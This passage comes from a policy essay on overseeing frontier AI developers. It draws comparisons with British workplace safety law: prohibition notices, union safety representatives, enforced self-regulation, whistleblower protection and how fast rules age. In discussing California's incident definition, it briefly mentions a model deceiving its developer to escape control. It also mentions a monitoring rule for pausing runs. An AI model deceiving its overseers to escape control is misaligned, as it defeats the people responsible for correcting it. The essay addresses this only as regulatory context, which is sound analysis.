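- Illinois relies on the private auditors that developers choose and pay.
- New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and enforce them. DWT notes that the department has almost a decade of experience in regulating cybersecurity.
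- Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its AI Office had a little over 100 staff in 2025, for all its work.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest equivalent to a prohibition notice. It would probably be slower to use, since the Commission is likely to start by requesting information and talking with the company. A few weeks is a long time to wait when millions of people are already using the model.

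Inspectors also need to hear about near misses. British employers must report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

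At the federal level, companies mostly submit to testing by agreement. Officials were already testing models in July, before they had settled the standards and timetable. Lehane wrote that the administration wanted a framework for cyber tests in place by early August. The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, shows that the government can act forcefully. But that order restricted foreign access, and a power designed to keep technology away from foreigners is poorly suited to dealing with a model that is dangerous to Americans too.

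### Union safety representatives

From October 1978, recognised trade unions in Britain could appoint safety representatives. These representatives may inspect the workplace every three months, investigate hazards and complaints, and see the employer's safety information. The employer must give them paid time for this work and for training, and must set up a safety committee if two of them ask for one. Safety representatives have no legal power to order a machine to stop, but a separate law protects employees who leave a place of serious and imminent danger.

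The best-known evidence that representatives prevent injuries comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl. It uses a 1990 survey to compare British manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements, allowing for other differences between the plants. There were about 11 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers decided everything alone, and about five where there was a joint committee and unions had appointed all the workers' representatives on it.

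A difference of more than half is large, but the survey looked at each plant only once. Managers who already cared about safety may have been more willing to set up a committee with the unions, so their attitude may explain some of the difference. Other biases, however, would make union plants look worse than they are, because unions tend to organise in dangerous plants and encourage members to report injuries. Paul Fenn and Simon Ashby found this pattern in a 1998 survey, where workplaces with more union members reported more injuries and illness.

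Theo Nichols, the critic of Robens, later reanalysed the 1990 data with David Walters and Ali Tasiran. They found that the advantage of one kind of committee over another was less clear-cut, but still concluded that having some members chosen by unions helped. Union representation probably reduces injuries, though perhaps by less than half.

Offshore workers got a weaker version in 1989, after Piper Alpha. The whole workforce on an installation elects the representatives, instead of unions appointing them. This gives non-members a vote, but a representative who annoys the operator doesn't automatically have a union's support. Many offshore workers were also contractors, whom the operator could decline to have back. Whyte describes a fear of victimisation that had long kept offshore workers from taking a full part in safety, and devotes a chapter of his thesis to whether the new arrangements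 overcame it.

### What AI staff can do

AI workers have no equivalent of the safety representative, but California gives some of them good protection as whistleblowers. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, to a federal authority or to a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send whoever made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except with any director accused in them.

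Illinois copied the internal channel but not the rule on the burden of proof, and left the rest to its general whistleblower law. In both states the new protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a test was never finished might have to rely on older, more general laws. The new protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist.

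A whistleblower also acts alone, and usually after something has gone wrong, whereas a safety representative can inspect beforehand and speak for many workers who want to stay anonymous. AI staff have acted together only informally. More than 1,200 of them signed the July petition for tools to slow AI development, for example, but this did not oblige anyone to consult them.

AI researchers' real power comes from being hard to replace. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, and their threat helped to bring him back. No roustabout on Piper Alpha had such influence. But the staff used it to support their chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him, and many stood to gain from a coming sale of shares. At the factory that Nichols and Armstrong studied, the managers' motto was "Safety before Production", yet Whyte notes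 that workers earned a bonus linked to production targets. Shares may give AI researchers a similar incentive, with much larger sums involved.

Factory workers also have a personal motive to stop unsafe work, since a machine press may close on their own hands. AI staff mostly lack this motive. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, the victims will probably be strangers, and giving staff the right to walk away from danger would not protect those strangers.

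The nearest thing to a power to stop work is OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a monitored run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is a good rule because it makes stopping the normal response to doubt, which it was not for the managers of the platforms around Piper Alpha. But the company created the rule and can withdraw it, and no law specifically protects an engineer who uses it.

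### Enforced self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out enforced self-regulation, a middle way between leaving firms alone and writing their rules for them. Each company drafts rules suited to its business, and a public authority approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then do most of the policing. If they fail, the authority tries persuasion, then penalties, and as a last resort can put the company out of business.

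When Braithwaite first proposed the idea in 1982, he included a legal duty for the head of compliance to tell the regulator if managers overruled the compliance staff. At OpenAI, the chief executive may act against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Under Braithwaite's scheme he could still do so, but the regulator would know about it that week.

No American law goes this far. California, New York and Illinois make a company's rules enforceable but don't require anyone to approve them, so they lack a safeguard against weak rules. A New York bill would partly close this gap by requiring the new office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, but it has not become law. The European system comes closer, since the AI Office sees the frameworks and can act on poor ones. But a company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval, whereas oil companies have had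 to wait for HSE to accept their safety cases since Cullen's reforms.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted their scheme had weaknesses. An authority that must approve every company's rules needs a large expert staff. Officials who negotiate with the same few firms for years may come to share those firms' views. A company can draft rules that satisfy the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. Compliance staff still depend on the company for their careers.

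Tombs and Whyte object more fundamentally that the approach assumes most firms want to obey the law and only a small minority offend. They think this assumption suits governments that want to spend less on inspection. Braithwaite wanted regulators to use persuasion backed by the threat of severe punishment, but in Tombs and Whyte's view, British regulators kept the persuasion and dropped the threat. Their inspection figures support this as a description of Britain in the 2000s, but don't show that the scheme must fail wherever a government funds it properly.

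The final threat in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, closing the company, is its least believable part when applied to AI. A government that hopes to beat China, and whose stock market depends heavily on a few companies, is unlikely to close one of them. It could more plausibly block the release of a single model, which would hurt the company enough to matter without ruining it. The power to stop a particular release is therefore more important in AI than the scheme suggests.

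### Whether outside rules would age too fast

Speed is a good argument for self-regulation, because companies can change their own rules in weeks, while the average British factory regulation took five years to write. Five years before December 2026, ChatGPT did not exist, and a regulator writing detailed tests then would have designed them for the wrong systems.

A statute that fixed today's tests in detail could force companies to spend their time on measurements that no longer meant anything, instead of better ones. Existing laws already show signs of this problem. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, though its legislators conceded that smaller models might one day be dangerous too. They told a state department to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that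 there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or AI that improves itself, and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

But this argument applies only to detailed rules. The general duties of the 1974 Act have lasted half a century because Parliament didn't specify the guard for each machine, and inspectors have used prohibition notices on equipment that didn't exist in 1974. A duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or a power to halt a release, would not go out of date when a new model appeared. Even detailed rules can be useful where a danger is stable and well understood, as the power-press regulations were in the 1960s.

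Another objection to requiring approval for every change is that a company that discovered a new danger might have to wait for permission to improve its safeguards. A regulator could avoid this by letting companies tighten their frameworks at once and requiring approval only for loosening them. Companies would then argue about whether a change tightened or loosened the framework. Anthropic's 2026 rewording of its threshold for novel weapons made one condition harder to meet and another easier, and an official would have needed to understand the biology to judge whether the policy had become weaker.
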